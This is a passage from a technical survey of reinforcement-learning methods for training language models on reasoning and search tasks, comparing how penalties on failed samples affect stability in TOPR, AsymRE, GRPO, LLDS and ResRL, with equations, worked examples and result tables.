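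Xie and colleagues tried this with three small models, of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH. The simplest method raised test accuracy by 0 to 60 points, and using GRPO's advantage added another 0 to 10. Some of the largest gains started from scores near zero on GSM8K, so the models were probably learning partly how to present an answer.

The researchers conclude that the advantage barely helps, but 10 points is about as much as GRPO's entire lead in the counting experiment, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either, because the second version also gives rare successes more weight and ignores prompts where every sample gets the same result. That version also needed eight times as many samples to train on the same number of answers.

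## Reusing old samples: why penalties become unstable

Drawing new samples for every update is slow. For some tasks, computing the reward alone takes minutes or even hours, as Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) note in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Many systems therefore use each sample for several updates, or keep training while other machines generate answers with an older copy of the model. Filtered training works well with these old samples, but a plain penalty on failures can become unstable and ruin a model that was improving.

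### The unbounded penalty

Suppose an older model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the samples and training now updates $\pi_\theta$. If the program simply applies rewards of +1 and −1 to the old samples, with no importance ratio, it tries on average to increase

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\;-\;\sum_{\text{wrong}}\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x).$$

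Le Roux and colleagues call this naive REINFORCE. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so the first sum has a maximum, which the model reaches when it produces the old successes in their original proportions. The second sum has no maximum, because $-\log\pi_\theta$ grows without limit as a failure's probability falls. It is 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. Training can therefore keep raising the objective by making a single failure less likely, long after the model has stopped producing it.

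Fresh samples prevent this because the model seldom generates an unlikely failure. In the four-answer example, the wrong answer D started with a probability of 0.1. The table shows how far penalties on D lower its logit as it becomes rarer:

| Current probability of D | Effect of one penalty | Average per fresh sample | Average per old sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
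| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

With fresh samples, the average push shrinks as the model makes the mistake less often. With old samples, D still makes up a tenth of the data, so the push doesn't shrink, and by the last row it is 100 times as strong as with fresh samples.

All of a language model's answers share the same parameters, so continuing to push down the probability of one answer also changes what the model writes elsewhere. If every answer had its own independent logit, a logit that fell forever would do little harm. Le Roux and colleagues describe the continuing push as a destructive force on the parameters that eventually produces degenerate text.

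The clipping in PPO and GRPO blocks this, but it also means that the program soon ignores most of an old batch.

### TOPR: penalties that fade

In March 2025, Le Roux and colleagues proposed Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which reduces the penalty on a failure as the failure becomes less likely. With rewards of +1 and −1, its update is

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\;-\;\sum_{\text{wrong}}\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)},\,1\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x),$$

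where the sums run over the old samples. Successes always have full weight. Failures are weighted by the importance ratio of the whole answer, up to a limit of 1. If the old model gave a failure a probability of 0.01 and the current model gives it 0.0001, the penalty has a weight of 0.01 instead of 1. For failures that have become rarer, this restores exactly the average push of fresh samples.

The taper acts quickly on long answers because the ratio is a product of per-token ratios. If each token of a 300-token failure becomes 1% less likely, the weight falls to $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05.

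Le Roux and colleagues present several methods as choices of a lower and an upper limit on the ratio. The last two columns show the resulting weight on a failure that had a probability of 0.01 when the old model wrote it:

| Method | Limits for successes | Limits for failures | Failure now at 0.0001 | Failure now at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive REINFORCE | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
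| Full importance sampling | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | 0.01 | 5 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Full importance sampling is correct on average but noisy. Truncation reduces the noise, but a success that has become unlikely gets almost no weight, so the model recovers it slowly. TOPR avoids this by treating successes as filtered training does. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the lower limit on the weight of failures must be exactly zero, because any higher limit makes the objective unbounded again if the data contain failures.

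If each answer has its own logit, TOPR and filtered training converge to the same distribution. In the four-answer example, both end with a probability of two thirds on A, one third on B and zero on the wrong answers. The penalties can change only how fast the model gets there and, in a real network, how the updates affect its answers to other prompts.

### Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For GSM8K, they sampled 16 answers to each of 7,473 training problems, then made one pass through this fixed data set. For MATH, they sampled 32 answers per problem. Because the samples were fixed, they became steadily more out of date during each run. The runs had no KL penalty and, by default, no baseline.

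On GSM8K, naive REINFORCE did well at first but then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers were malformed. PPO made little progress because most samples soon fell outside its clipping range of 0.2. DPO was much more stable, but TOPR was clearly more accurate. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the model's single-attempt accuracy. The paper presents these comparisons as learning curves, without exact figures for the gaps.

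Training on only the successes was also stable, but substantially less accurate than TOPR. TOPR's extra accuracy came mainly from problems that the model had rarely or never solved. This is better evidence for penalties than most of the earlier comparisons, because both methods drew on the same samples. However, about a third of the samples were failures, so one pass without them uses that much less data and probably makes fewer updates. TOPR's first updates are also twice as large on average, because the failures contribute as much as the successes, and in the same direction. Positive-only training might have narrowed the gap with more passes.

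Part of the gain came from better formatting. An answer without the phrase "The answer is" counted as wrong, and TOPR was the only one of the four methods that greatly reduced such answers. Formatting also explained part of the gain when an 8B model was trained to judge solutions to MATH problems. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, while the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Among readable verdicts, accuracy rose from about 50% to 72%. Using the verdicts to weight a vote among 32 solutions raised the vote's accuracy from 55.5% without a judge to 61.5%.

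In the standard set-up, the upper limit on the ratio mattered less than the theory might suggest. Full importance sampling performed as well as TOPR. Its gradients kept growing, but the training program masked the problem by shrinking any gradient above a certain size. When the researchers loosened that safeguard and raised the share of failures to 60%, full importance sampling increased the model's bad answers from 12% before training to 31% by the end, while TOPR still improved the model.

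#### The share of successes

To vary the balance, Le Roux and colleagues built two sets of 50,000 samples, one with 10% successes and the other with 50%. They then changed the baseline $c$, which gives each success a weight of $1-c$ and each failure $1+c$. If a fraction $p$ of the samples are correct, successes make up an effective share of

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}.$$

With $p$ = 0.5 and $c$ = 0.8, for example, each success has a weight of 0.2 and each failure 1.8, so the effective share of successes is 10%. These are the weights before TOPR applies the importance ratio to the failures.

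Accuracy was highest when the effective share of successes was about 10% to 20%, whichever set was used, and fell markedly once it passed 50%. The best share was similar on MATH. TOPR beat truncated importance sampling when successes were few, but truncated importance sampling reached a slightly higher peak. The tests therefore support fading penalties more strongly than giving every success full weight.

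A lower share of successes also shifts the emphasis to harder problems, because they supply most of the failures. Le Roux and colleagues note that accuracy seemed to follow this shift. The best share of successes may therefore partly reflect which problems the model learned from. Similarly, in programming experiments by Decugis and colleagues, emphasising hard prompts produced much of the gain.

#### Several rounds

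In the last experiment, the researchers drew new samples from the latest model at the start of each round and trained on 50,000 of them. TOPR kept improving and learned faster than positive-only training on both data sets.

As the model improved, most samples became correct, and the data moved away from the best balance of correct and incorrect answers. The researchers corrected this by drawing 64 answers per problem, keeping only the first correct one, and filling the rest of the 50,000 samples with randomly chosen incorrect answers. They named the technique Anna Karenina sampling, after the novel's opening line about happy and unhappy families. On GSM8K it reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model had few extra correct answers to discard.

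The paper's claim that an 8-billion-parameter model matches one with 70 billion refers to a different starting model, an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 that was already much better at reasoning. After training with TOPR and Anna Karenina sampling, its majority vote over 16 answers was slightly more accurate than that of Llama 3 70B.

### What the baseline does to old samples

A fixed baseline leaves the average update unchanged on fresh samples. Le Roux and colleagues show what happens when the samples are old. Apart from a constant, naive REINFORCE with a baseline $c$ minimises

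$$R^+\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}^+\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\;-\;R^-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}^-\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\;-\;c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}^+$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}^-$ are the old model's answers restricted to successes and to failures. With rewards of +1 and −1, $R^+$ and $R^-$ are the shares of successes and failures. The first term pulls the model towards the old successes, and the second pushes it away from the old failures. The third pulls the model towards everything the old model wrote if the baseline $c$ is negative, and pushes it away if $c$ is positive. When the two models are identical, the third term has a slope of zero, so the baseline has no such effect on fresh samples.

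Lowering the baseline can therefore stabilise training without an importance ratio. Le Roux and colleagues object that guaranteeing stability generally requires a baseline as low as the smallest reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, that means $c$ = −1, which gives failures no weight and makes the method the same as filtered training.

### AsymRE: a slightly lower baseline

Arnal and colleagues recommend a much smaller change. Their method, Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), uses no importance ratio and sets the baseline slightly below the average reward, which favours successes. They reason that a model learns less from another model's failures because it might never have produced them itself.

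They prove where training on a fixed set of old samples ends if every answer has its own logit. Let $V$ be the baseline and $V_{\text{old}}$ the old model's average reward. If $V<V_{\text{old}}$, the final probability of an answer is

$$\frac{\max\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,(r(a)-V)-\tau,\,0\big)}{V_{\text{old}}-V},$$

where the constant $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the four-answer example, with rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.3. The formula and its counterpart for $V=V_{\text{old}}$ give these end points, in per cent:

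| Baseline | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 55.0 | 27.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 0 (successes only) | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 (the average reward) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A very low baseline leaves some errors, and raising it removes them but also reduces variety. Answer B disappears once the baseline passes about 0.22. In general, more answers disappear as the baseline rises, and usually only one is left when it reaches the average reward. GRPO without clipping or division by the standard deviation uses the average reward as its baseline.

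When the baseline is above the average reward, the answer the model settles on depends on where training starts, and it can even be wrong. Suppose rewards are +1 and −1 with no baseline, and the current model has drifted until it nearly always gives the wrong answer D. The old data still contain six C's for every D, and each penalty on C shifts probability to D. On average, D's logit rises by 0.3 per sample and A's by only 0.2, so the model keeps answering D. The average update on fresh samples could not favour D in this way.

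The two papers give different limits for the baseline because they mean different things by stability. In the example, any baseline between 0 and 0.3 makes C's probability converge to zero while its logit keeps falling. Arnal and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge, even though the objective is unbounded, as Le Roux and colleagues say. The proof is less reassuring for language models, because logits that fall forever may cause problems in a real network.

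#### Bandits and language models

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on 100 options with random rewards, where the old model's average reward was 0.54. Many options kept some probability when the baseline was below 0.54, but a single suboptimal option took all of it when the baseline was 0.54 or higher. Replacing the old model every 500 steps, for 40 rounds, could not restore the lost options. Training with a baseline just below 0.54, such as 0.525, also ended with less reward than training with a baseline of 0.5 or lower.

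Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B models were then trained on MATH with eight answers per prompt. The copy of the model that generated the answers was updated only every 250 training steps. The baseline was the average reward of the eight answers to a prompt, plus a shift between −0.5 and +0.3. As the shift rose towards zero, training accuracy tended to increase, as did test accuracy to a lesser extent. Both collapsed when the shift was zero or higher, and they collapsed sooner with larger shifts. In a separate comparison on Llama, all seven runs with a shift of zero collapsed, while seven runs with a shift of −0.1 remained stable.

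Arnal and colleagues therefore suggest shifting the baseline by about −0.1 when rewards are +1 and −1. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, this changes the weight of each success from 1.5 to 1.6 and that of each failure from −0.5 to −0.4. If all eight answers are wrong, each gets a weight of +0.1, so training slightly reinforces these mistakes. With a shift of −0.5, failures have a positive weight on every prompt that the old model solves less than 25% of the time, which may be why models trained with the lowest baselines learned slowly.

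The original shift is negative and favours successes. Decugis and colleagues later wrote it with the opposite sign, adding 0.01 to the group's average, and described the method as a bias towards failures.

#### Why the advice differs

In a data set with equal numbers of successes and failures, Le Roux and colleagues got the best results from TOPR with a baseline of about 0.6 to 0.8, well above the average reward of zero. Arnal and colleagues, using AsymRE, saw training collapse at any baseline at or above the average. The most likely reason for the difference is TOPR's importance ratio, which shrinks a heavy penalty as the model becomes less likely to produce the failed sample. AsymRE doesn't use this ratio, so the penalty stays at full strength until the program draws new samples.

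The collapse of naive REINFORCE in the TOPR experiments fits both accounts. Its baseline of zero was below the average reward for the whole data set, since about two thirds of the samples were correct. But it was above the average reward for each prompt that the model solved less than half the time, which is where the theory predicts instability.

Neither result contradicts the success of Weighted-REINFORCE, which gave failures ten times the weight of successes. Zhu and colleagues drew new samples every four updates and clipped the ratio, so their penalties had little time to become unstable.

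### Later theory and tests

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) requires that training on old samples leave an already optimal model unchanged on average, and proves that a broad class of methods can meet this theoretical requirement in only two ways. One is to use the importance ratio of the whole answer, whose noise typically grows exponentially with the answer's length. The other is to combine a KL penalty with the right baseline, such as the group's average.

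The KL penalty solves the problem by changing the reward. Each answer's reward becomes

$$r(a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As a failure becomes less likely, its adjusted reward rises. Suppose the starting model in the four-answer example is the reference, with $\beta$ = 1 and rewards of 1 and 0. At the optimum, A has a probability of 35.9%, B 17.9%, C 39.6% and D 6.6%, and the adjusted reward of all four is 0.42. Every advantage is then zero, so old samples cannot move the model, whichever model wrote them. If training pushed C below 39.6%, its adjusted reward would exceed the others and the penalty would turn into a reward. The price is that this optimum still contains many errors. A smaller $\beta$ removes most of them but also weakens the protection.

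Cao and colleagues also give a reason for AsymRE's lower baseline. Old samples provide little evidence about answers that the old model seldom wrote, so a learner can wrongly favour some of them. Lowering the baseline adds a small amount of imitation of the whole old batch, which discourages this. With this shift, their guarantee requires the old samples to cover only what one good model might write, rather than what every candidate model might write. Their version includes a KL penalty, unlike the one that Arnal and colleagues tested, and its shift shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts.

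*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline, without assuming which model wrote the answers. The derivation starts from the goal of raising reward while staying close to the current model. At the optimum, any two answers satisfy a fixed relation between their rewards and their changes in log-probability. One gradient step towards this relation is the REINFORCE update. The derivation does not guarantee that many such steps lead to a good model, and the paper gives an example with three options where unsuitable data lead to a suboptimal choice.

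They conclude that GRPO's clipping matters much more than its importance ratio, because clipping limits how far old data can move the model. They also find that the clipping range can often be far wider than usual without making training unstable. A wider range might have helped PPO in the TOPR experiments.

Other researchers reduce the penalties without recording old probabilities, which are awkward to pass between the machines that generate samples and those that train. In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) present two such methods. The simpler one multiplies all penalties by a fixed number below 1, which they say made training substantially more stable. The other, ASymPO, divides the weight of every answer by $S$, the answer's current average negative log-probability per token, which measures how unlikely the answer has become.

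This fades penalties much more slowly than TOPR does. When the probability of a single-token failure falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, $S$ doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, so the weight halves, whereas TOPR divides it by 100. The total penalty also remains unbounded in principle, because pushes of $1/S$ add up to $\log S$, which has no maximum. ASymPO proves that the loss values of successes and failures balance, but the gradients, which determine how the model is updated, need not balance.

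Independent results for AsymRE are less favourable than the original ones. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) added AsymRE's lower baseline to group-normalised training of Qwen3-8B-Base. In one setting, average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 48.5%, but the gains were inconsistent across the tests.

Very old samples can still be useful. According to an abstract reproduced by OpenTrain AI, the method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) trained effectively on samples from a model more than 400 updates behind the one being trained, and it also beat GRPO with importance sampling on competition mathematics.

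## Search agents: when penalties lower the probability of correct answers

Penalties can also harm training when every sample is fresh. A penalty on a failed answer also applies to its correct steps, so correct answers that use the same steps can become less likely. This effect, called likelihood displacement, may explain why GRPO training often collapses when models learn to use a search engine.

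### Two solutions with nine steps in common

Suppose a model writes two ten-step solutions to the same problem. The first nine steps are identical, and the last step is right in one and wrong in the other. GRPO weights the two solutions +1 and −1. The reward and the penalty cancel on the nine shared steps, so the whole update acts on the last step.

The effect on the correct solution follows from the gradients. Let $g^+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct samples in a group, and $g^-$ the average over the wrong ones. GRPO gives both sides equal total weight, so it moves the parameters along $g^+-g^-$. For a small step, the average log-probability of the correct samples changes in proportion to

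$$\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-.$$

Suppose each step contributes one unit in its own direction. The reward then adds 10 units to the correct solution's log-probability and the penalty removes 9, leaving a gain of 1. But suppose the wrong solution contains the same nine steps in less likely wording. Unlikely tokens have larger gradients, and if these are 20% larger, the penalty removes 10.8 units and the correct solution becomes less likely.

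A gain of 1 instead of 10 isn't necessarily a problem, because the shared steps don't separate success from failure and it makes sense to concentrate on the step that does. An actual fall in the probability of correct answers is more worrying, and it depends on the group being small. Averaged over everything the model might write, $g^-$ points in the opposite direction to $g^+$, as the four-answer example showed, so penalties would make correct answers more likely. But a group of five or eight samples may contain one success, several failures that are nearly identical to it, and few of the unrelated failures that would offset them.

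### Testing one update at a time

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* identified this problem in GRPO in May 2025, after Razin and colleagues described it in DPO. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update, measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers changed, and restored the original model before the next question.

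On three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the probability of correct answers rose only slightly for many questions, and on a distilled DeepSeek model it fell for a sizeable share. The researchers call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they set the negative advantages to zero, the rise was several times larger for many questions. But it was smaller for some questions on the mathematics model, so penalties sometimes help raise the probability of correct answers.

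The questions with the smallest changes often had wrong answers that were nearly right. In one, the task was to count the odd numbers among the primes below 30. The correct solution lists the primes, lists the odd numbers and counts nine in common. A failed solution follows the same steps but omits 29 from the list of odd numbers, so it counts eight. The penalty also applies to its correct list of primes and its sound plan.

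The proposed remedy, NTHR, scores each token of a wrong answer by how much penalising it would lower the probability of the correct answers, then reduces the penalty on the highest-scoring tokens. In the example, these include "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Removing the penalty from these tokens raised the correct answers' probability more than removing it from the same number of random tokens.

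Accuracy changed much less. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy over five tests was 41.1% for GRPO, 39.8% without penalties and 41.9% with NTHR. One problem on the 30-problem AIME test accounts for most of NTHR's lead over GRPO and about half of GRPO's lead over training without penalties. In the other four comparisons, NTHR led GRPO by 0.9 to 2.4 points. Training without penalties usually raised the likelihood of correct answers most but scored lowest of the three, so a larger rise in likelihood is not a reliable sign of better training.

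### From stagnation to collapse

The effect appears to be more serious in models that search. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Search-R1, a method for training models to answer questions using a search engine. The model writes reasoning and a query, a retriever returns three passages from Wikipedia, and the model searches again or answers. The reward depends on the final answer. The model is not trained to predict the retrieved text, but it reads that text before writing its next action.

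They tracked the log-probability of correct answers throughout a training run:

| Stage | Training steps | Log-probability of correct answers | Reward | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Before about 60 | Nearly constant | Rises | No surge |
| Slow decay | About 60 to 120 | Falls slowly | Rises | Stable |
| Acceleration | After about 120 | Falls sharply | Starts to fall | Surge until training collapses |

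Entropy also rose sharply before the collapse, while answer length and the share of valid searches barely changed. All four Qwen2.5 models in the study collapsed within 300 steps.

To check that GRPO itself was lowering the probabilities, the researchers repeated the one-update test at several points in the training of a 3-billion-parameter model. They took 50 training questions, sampled eight answers to each and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of the correct answers on more than half of these questions.

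#### Similar failures that the model finds unlikely

Deng and colleagues identify two conditions under which this happens. The model must represent the failures much as it represents successes, and it must find the failures unlikely. Both conditions come from a formula that compares each token of a correct answer with each token of a wrong one. Their interference is

$$\langle e_{y^+}-\pi^+,\;e_{y^-}-\pi^-\rangle\;\langle h^+,\,h^-\rangle.$$

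Here $h$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token. The prediction error $e_y-\pi$ lists the logit changes that rewarding the token would cause, as in the four-answer example. When the product is large and positive, penalising the wrong answer's token also lowers the probability of the correct answer's token.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, the hidden states are the same length and point the same way, and both answers contain the same token. If the model gave it a probability of 90% in the correct answer, the reward raises it with a strength of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. If the model gave it only 50% in the wrong answer, the penalty lowers it with a strength of 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1, five times as much. (The two hidden states can't be quite identical, or the probabilities would be equal.)

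Both conditions are common in search. Successful and failed attempts often begin with equivalent queries. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of failed answers retrieved the same documents as the first query in a successful answer. The probability of this first action also fell faster than that of the second. Retrieved passages differ from the model's own writing, and each additional search made the model's later text less likely.

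In one pair of attempts, the model searched for the winner of the 2015 final of the NRL, Australia's rugby league competition. Both attempts used almost the same query and found much the same evidence. In one, the model answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and earned the reward, but in the other it answered "North Queensland" and received a penalty on everything it had written, including the good search. In a failed attempt at another question, the model wrote a long stretch of nonsense before it searched. Such responses have a large influence on the update because they have low probability and many tokens.

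Deng and colleagues argue that as both correct and wrong answers become less likely, prediction errors grow and the penalties interfere more strongly, which lowers the probabilities further.

The decay alone does not prove harm. If the model starts phrasing correct answers in more ways, each version becomes less likely even as the total probability of a correct answer rises. The reward did rise during the slow decay. Other researchers attribute the collapse to the mismatch between sampling and training programs, or to unlikely failures with extreme importance ratios. Deng and colleagues object that neither explains why PPO is more stable. PPO's learned baseline could help somewhat by valuing a good search separately from the answer that follows, but their experiments do not isolate this effect.

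#### Stopping the fall

Their remedy, LLDS, leaves the penalties in place and adds a cost when good answers lose probability. It covers correct answers and those from groups whose advantages are all zero. For each action, such as one search, the program checks whether the total log-probability has fallen since the model generated it. If so, it adds

$$\lambda\sum_k\max\big(0,\;\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k)-\log\pi_\theta(y_k)\big)$$

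to the loss, averaged over the tokens, where $y_k$ are the tokens of the action. Suppose the log-probabilities of three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The total has fallen, so the two losses add up to 0.4, and the program multiplies this by $\lambda$. If the changes were −0.1, +0.3 and −0.1, the total would have risen and there would be no cost.

With $\lambda$ = 0.01, the collapse came at about step 220 instead of 200. With 0.2, training remained stable. These are the average shares of exactly matching answers on seven question-answering tests, in per cent:

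| Qwen2.5 model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, base | 30.3 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| 3B, instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| 7B, base | 43.1 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 38.5 | 39.6 | 48.3 |

The PPO and GRPO scores come from the original Search-R1 experiments. The GRPO scores are from the best checkpoint before the collapse, so the comparison does not exaggerate the damage. On the 3B base model, a version that protects the final answer less strongly reached 44.0%. The abstract gives the gain over GRPO as 45.2%, but the rise from 31.2% to 44.0% is 12.8 points, or 41%. Part of the gain came from the model making more than two searches per question instead of one.

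LLDS's success shows that preventing these falls can stabilise training. It is weaker evidence that penalties on shared steps caused the collapse, because LLDS counteracts any fall in a good answer's probability, whatever the cause. LLDS also has no effect until the model has changed since sampling. Deng and colleagues split each batch into two parts, so if the program uses each part once, LLDS can affect only the second update. LLDS is therefore closer to a one-sided limit on drift than to a way of separating good steps from bad ones.

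### ResRL: smaller penalties on familiar-looking tokens

A method from May 2026 tries to make that separation. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, estimate how much of each failed token's hidden state also occurs in successful answers, and shrink the penalty accordingly. For each prompt, the program:

1. takes the hidden states of up to 4,096 tokens from correct answers, normalises them and subtracts their average;
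2. finds the 64 directions in which these states vary most;
3. treats each token of a wrong answer in the same way and measures the part of its hidden state that lies outside those directions, called the residual;
4. gives tokens with large residuals the full penalty and tokens with small ones a reduced penalty.

The residual is $\|x-Px\|^2/d$, where $x$ is the adjusted hidden state, $d$ is its number of entries and $P$ is the projection onto the 64 directions. Suppose the states had only three entries and correct answers varied only in the first two. A failed token at (3, 0, 1) would have a residual of 1/3, while one at (1, 0, 3) would have a residual of 3 and receive a larger penalty. The program sets the scale from the residuals of all failed tokens for the same prompt. It also multiplies the advantages of successes by 0.1, a factor borrowed from Weighted-REINFORCE.

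With eight directions, the method missed much of what successful samples had in common and penalised it. With 128 or more, the directions also covered parts of the errors, and training became less stable.

#### The 9.4% and 7.0% gains

Lin and colleagues report gains over "NSR" of 9.4% in avg@16, the average accuracy of 16 answers, and 7.0% in pass@128. Their NSR baseline is Weighted-REINFORCE, which also rewards successes slightly, so these are not gains over pure negative-only training. The 9.4% is a relative gain, as average accuracy on six mathematics tests with Qwen3-4B rose from 52.1% to 57.0%, or 4.9 points. The 7.0% covers three of those tests and is probably relative too, like the paper's other gains, but the paper shows these results only as curves.

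The average accuracies across model sizes, in per cent, were:

| Qwen3 model | Weighted-REINFORCE | ResRL | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 47.5 | 48.6 | 1.1 | 2.3% |
| 4B | 52.1 | 57.0 | 4.9 | 9.4% |
| 8B | 61.9 | 64.7 | 2.8 | 4.5% |
| 32B | 64.4 | 68.3 | 3.9 | 6.1% |

The headline figure is thus the largest of the four. The results also warrant some caution because the 1.7B model's scores on two AIME tests are 34.9% and 29.6% in the paper's appendix but 26.9% and 21.3% in the main results. The published ablations vary the number of directions, the layer and the normalisation, but none weights every failed token equally while leaving the rest of ResRL unchanged. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from sparing shared content.

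Shared content should matter even more in long tasks with many actions. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, ResRL completed 86.7% of tasks and GRPO 74.8%, although Lin and colleagues took the GRPO score from an earlier paper.

The method's main weakness is that it bases penalties on similarity to correct answers, which is an unreliable guide to correctness. A wrong calculation in ordinary mathematical language may look much like a correct one and get a small penalty, while a valid step from an unusual method may get the full penalty. The risk is greatest when few of a prompt's sampled answers are correct. Lin and colleagues sampled only four answers per prompt, so the penalties may depend on similarity to a single correct answer.

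### Length rewards on wrong answers

A June 2026 study found another way in which failed answers can destabilise GRPO, this time through rewards for short answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems in groups of 16. Besides the reward of 1 for being correct, correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. In some runs, wrong answers also had a reward that depended on length, with a strength of $\beta$. Accuracy on MATH-500 and average answer length after 1,200 steps were:

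| Length signal on wrong answers | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| None ($\beta$ = 0), first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| None ($\beta$ = 0), second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| $\beta$ = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| $\beta$ = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| $\beta$ = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Every run with a length signal on wrong answers collapsed, but so did one of the two runs that rewarded brevity only in correct answers. The correct-only signal looks safer, but there is very little evidence for this. The collapses are not evidence against penalising wrong answers for being wrong, because ordinary GRPO with no length signal also penalised them and still scored 88.8% after 1,000 steps.

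A tiny length signal can matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When all 16 answers to a prompt are wrong, the prompt normally contributes nothing to the update. But if half the answers have 1,000 tokens and half have 2,000, then with $\beta$ = 0.01 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, their rewards differ by only 0.0012, and the division turns this difference into advantages of about +1 and −1. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, although Lee and colleagues state that the advantages can grow without limit as the lengths converge. Advantages within this bound are still large enough for the prompt to train the model on length alone.

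The same amplification applies to the brevity bonus when all 16 answers in a group are correct. If the model solves a prompt 90% of the time, 19% of that prompt's groups are all correct and almost none are all wrong. The bonus on correct answers may therefore have caused much of the shortening in every run.

The role of wrong answers is also uncertain. The reward, as printed, subtracts $\beta(1-\ell/L)$ from wrong answers, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is the limit. This penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, but the paper's explanation depends on the opposite. Another method in the study, GRPO-LEAD, also collapsed, and the formula that Lee and colleagues list for it gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length.

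The paper's method, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct answers, measures brevity against the recent typical length, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. In a single run, it scored 88.4% with 2,134 tokens per answer.

### Dropping, shrinking or aiming the penalty

Dropping failed samples removes the conflict over shared steps, but it lowered accuracy in these experiments. Filtered training on successful searches averaged 26.5% with the 3B search models and 34.8% with the 7B models. Both scores are below those of GRPO's best checkpoints before collapse, though only by 0.2 points for the 7B base model. The methods also differed in how fresh their samples were, so penalties may account for only part of the gap.

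Reducing all penalties by the same factor is simple and had already helped with old samples. In the example with nine shared steps, halving the penalty would raise the correct solution's gain from 1 unit to 5.5. But it would also discourage the one wrong step half as much, and leave a net reward on the nine shared steps, which did not decide the result.

Directing the penalty at the error avoids this trade-off if the program can find the error. NTHR and ResRL use similarity to find it, which needs no extra samples. Sampling continuations from each step, as Setlur and colleagues did, tests a step's usefulness more directly but takes many more samples. Tree-GRPO applies a related idea to search. It branches several attempts from a common beginning and compares only what follows. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, Tree-GRPO averaged 42.4% at 3B and 43.9% at 7B, well above GRPO's best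 checkpoints but below the best LLDS results. If there is enough compute for the extra branches, a search agent could be trained with both methods, since LLDS changes only the loss.

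## Checkers that make mistakes: which samples can be trusted

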